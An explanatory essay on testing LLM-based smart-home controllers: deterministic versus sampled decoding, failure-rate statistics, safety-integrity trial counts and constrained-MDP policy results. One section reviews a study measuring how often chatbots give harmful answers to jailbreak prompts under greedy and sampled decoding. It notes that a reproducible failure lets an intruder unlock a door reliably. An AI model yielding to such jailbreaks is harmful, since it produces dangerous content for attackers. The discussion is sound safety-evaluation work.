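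If the controller is deterministic, repeating "goodnight" with the devices in the same state adds no evidence after the first run. If the controller samples its outputs, each repeat adds evidence, but only about "goodnight". Either way, the engineer has to vary the requests to learn how the controller handles other ones.

Determinism reduces the testing needed when the list of possible inputs is short, though no such list exists when users can phrase requests freely. The sentence template described earlier accepts 160 sentences. With the devices in a fixed state, 160 runs would show exactly which sentences fail on a deterministic controller. To show that a sampling controller fails on each sentence less than once in 1,000 runs, an engineer would need about 3,000 runs per sentence, or 480,000 in total.

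A random sample of requests can miss rare ones. A request that makes up 1 in 10,000 requests has a 74 percent chance of never appearing in 3,000 trials. A request like "There's smoke, open the door" might be that rare, so the engineer has to test such requests separately.

The trial count also becomes very large for the rates in IEC 61508. In a home with 50 requests a day, the upper limit for SIL 1 is one dangerous failure in about 208,000 requests. Supporting that rate takes about 624,000 trials without a dangerous failure, which is 34 years of requests from that household. A server could run the trials much faster, but somebody would have to collect 624,000 realistic requests and judge the results.

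### Two homes with 18 failures a year

If two homes each make 50 requests a day, or 18,250 a year, and their controllers fail on average once in 1,000 requests, each home has about 18 failures a year. In the first home, every request could have the same small chance of failing. In the second, a deterministic controller could wrongly unlock the front door every time someone says "night then, see you", which the residents say about once every 20 days.

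The first home's failures occur at random, like hardware failures, although nothing has worn out. The second home's failures come from what the ILO Encyclopaedia calls a systematic fault.

| | Random failures | One failing phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that 3,000 random requests reveal a failure | 95% | 95% |
| Chance that one run of 200 listed phrases reveals a failure | 18% | 100% if the phrase is listed, otherwise 0% |
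| Chance that 15 runs of the same list reveal a failure | 95% | 100% if the phrase is listed, otherwise 0% |
| Chance that a failed request fails again | 0.1% | 100% |
| Failures a year after fixing one failed phrase | About 18 | 0 |
| Failures with a majority vote of three runs | About one in 18 years | 18 a year |

Testing with random requests detects both problems equally well, but the problem in the second home is easier to diagnose and repair. In the first home, an engineer who repeats a failed request will almost always see it work, and may blame the microphone. No single phrase needs fixing, and a repair such as a lower temperature takes another 3,000 clean trials to confirm. In the second home, the failure recurs every time, so the engineer can find the cause, add a template for the phrase and confirm the repair with one run.

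Taking a majority vote over three runs helps only in the first home, because a fixed failure occurs in every run. If the first home's failures are independent, two or more of the three runs fail about three times in a million. An engineer can therefore remove nearly all the random failures without knowing their cause, although each request then needs three times as much computing.

Two homes with the same average failure rate can also differ in who experiences the failures. Suppose Ana, Ben and Rosa live in the second home and each make a third of the requests, but only Rosa says "night then, see you". All 18 failures follow her requests, so her failure rate is about 3 in 1,000, while Ana and Ben have none. In the first home, each of them would have about six failures a year. The people with unusual wording are often children, guests or people speaking a second language, so a certifier should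 ask for failure rates by group of speakers as well as the overall rate.

Residents can learn to avoid a phrase that always fails, but this one unlocks the door just as the family goes to bed, so they may not notice. An intruder who discovers it can use it reliably. Joshi and colleagues make this point about chatbots, where determinism makes an attack reproducible once somebody has found it. In the first home, an intruder would need about 700 attempts for an even chance of any error, let alone one that unlocked the door.

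### What a single greedy run leaves out

Joshi and colleagues also argue that testing a model with one deterministic run per prompt understates its risk. If the model's most probable answer to a prompt is safe, a greedy test records no risk, even if other possible answers are harmful. If the total probability of harmful answers is $q$, the chance that at least one of $k$ random answers is harmful is

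$$r_k = 1 - (1-q)^k$$

With $q$ at 1 percent and 16 answers, that chance is about 15 percent. In one of the paper's examples, the greedy answer to a prompt was safe, but 3 of 16 answers were harmful.

The paper compares the two kinds of test on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into writing something dangerous. These are four of its seven models:

| Model | Greedy answer harmful | At least one of eight random answers harmful |
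|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 30% | 55% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% |

For DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 89 percent of the risk in the eight-answer test came from prompts that had passed the greedy test. However, the table's caption describes the pattern in these results as occurring "in our simulations", and another table's caption labels its values as simulated. The figures may therefore illustrate the argument rather than record how the models behaved, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect is in practice.

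The comparison also changes two things, replacing greedy choice with sampling and one answer with eight. A rate of 28 percent over eight answers is compatible with a rate as low as 4 percent for a single random answer, close to the greedy rate of 3 percent. For LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rate for a single random answer could be as low as 4.7 percent, below its greedy rate of 6 percent. So even if the figures are measurements, they don't show that one random answer is more dangerous than one greedy answer.

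For a home controller, the eight answers could be its responses to "goodnight" on eight evenings. A model that gives "unlock" a probability of 1 percent passes a test that uses greedy decoding, but if the controller samples in use, it has about an 8 percent chance of unlocking the door at least once over those evenings.

Tests should run the controller as it will run in the home. Joshi and colleagues' definition of risk supports this because it applies to a model together with its method of choosing tokens. The test should therefore choose tokens the same way the controller will, whether greedily or by sampling. Many developers will have to test with sampling, because several suppliers no longer accept a temperature setting. The test also needs the same model version, server load and external checks as in the home, and it should count unsafe effects on devices rather than unsafe text.

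A few runs with random sampling can still help when testing a greedy controller. If they produce different commands for the same phrase, a small change of wording or a model update could change the greedy controller's command too.

A few dozen repeated tests can't establish a low failure rate. Joshi and colleagues recommend 4 to 16 samples per prompt and suggest that 32 are enough for a precise estimate unless harmful answers are very rare. But 32 safe answers to one prompt are evidence only that the failure rate for that prompt is below 9 percent, and a door controller should give harmful answers much less often than that.

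### When the best policy has to randomise

Control theory provides a different argument for randomness. In a constrained decision problem, a controller tries to get as much reward as possible while keeping some unwanted quantity within a limit. When the limit applies to the average of that quantity, the best policy, or rule for choosing actions, may have to choose at random.

Suppose that each hour a heater can either boost, which gives one unit of comfort and uses one unit of energy, or rest, which gives and uses nothing. The average energy use may be at most half a unit an hour. If the heater boosts with probability $p$, its average comfort and energy use are both $p$, so the problem is

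$$\max_p \; p \quad \text{subject to} \quad p \le 0.5$$

Always boosting breaks the limit and always resting gives no comfort. The best policy is to toss a fair coin each hour. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) describes a similar two-action problem in which tossing a fair coin is the only optimal policy among those that ignore the time.

A controller that remembers the previous hour can get the same averages by alternating between boosting and resting, so the randomness in this example makes up for a lack of memory.

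Now suppose that the heater must use at most one unit of energy over two hours on every run. If a coin toss decides each hour whether it boosts, it uses one unit on average, but it boosts twice and breaks the limit in a quarter of runs. Boosting in the first hour and resting in the second gives the same average comfort and never breaks the limit.

McMahan and Zhu (2023) proved in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that when a cost limit must hold at every moment of every run, some deterministic policy does at least as well as any randomised one. If a randomised policy never breaks the limit, every action it might choose must be safe, because an unsafe one would eventually come up. The controller can therefore always take whichever of those actions leads to the largest reward, so choosing among them at random gains nothing. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision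 Processes* (2023) uses similar reasoning for problems with limits that apply after every possible history.

The deterministic policy may need to keep a running total of the cost. McMahan and Zhu give the example of a car that must not run out of fuel. A driver who doesn't know how much is left has to be either overcautious or reckless.

Deterministic policies also have practical attractions. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random, which few passengers would accept even if its average risk were low. When the limits apply to averages, engineers can compute the best randomised policy efficiently, but finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard, so the computing time can grow enormously with problem size. The paper's method finds nearly optimal deterministic policies much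 faster.

A failure-rate target limits an average. McMahan and Zhu show that the best policy under a limit on the average cost, or on the probability of exceeding a budget, can break a limit meant to hold on every run, and by any amount. A controller could meet a target of at most 1 failure in 1,000 requests and still heat the bedroom to 35 °C during one of those failures. If the room must never exceed 24 °C, the engineer has to specify that limit separately and enforce it with a check on every command.
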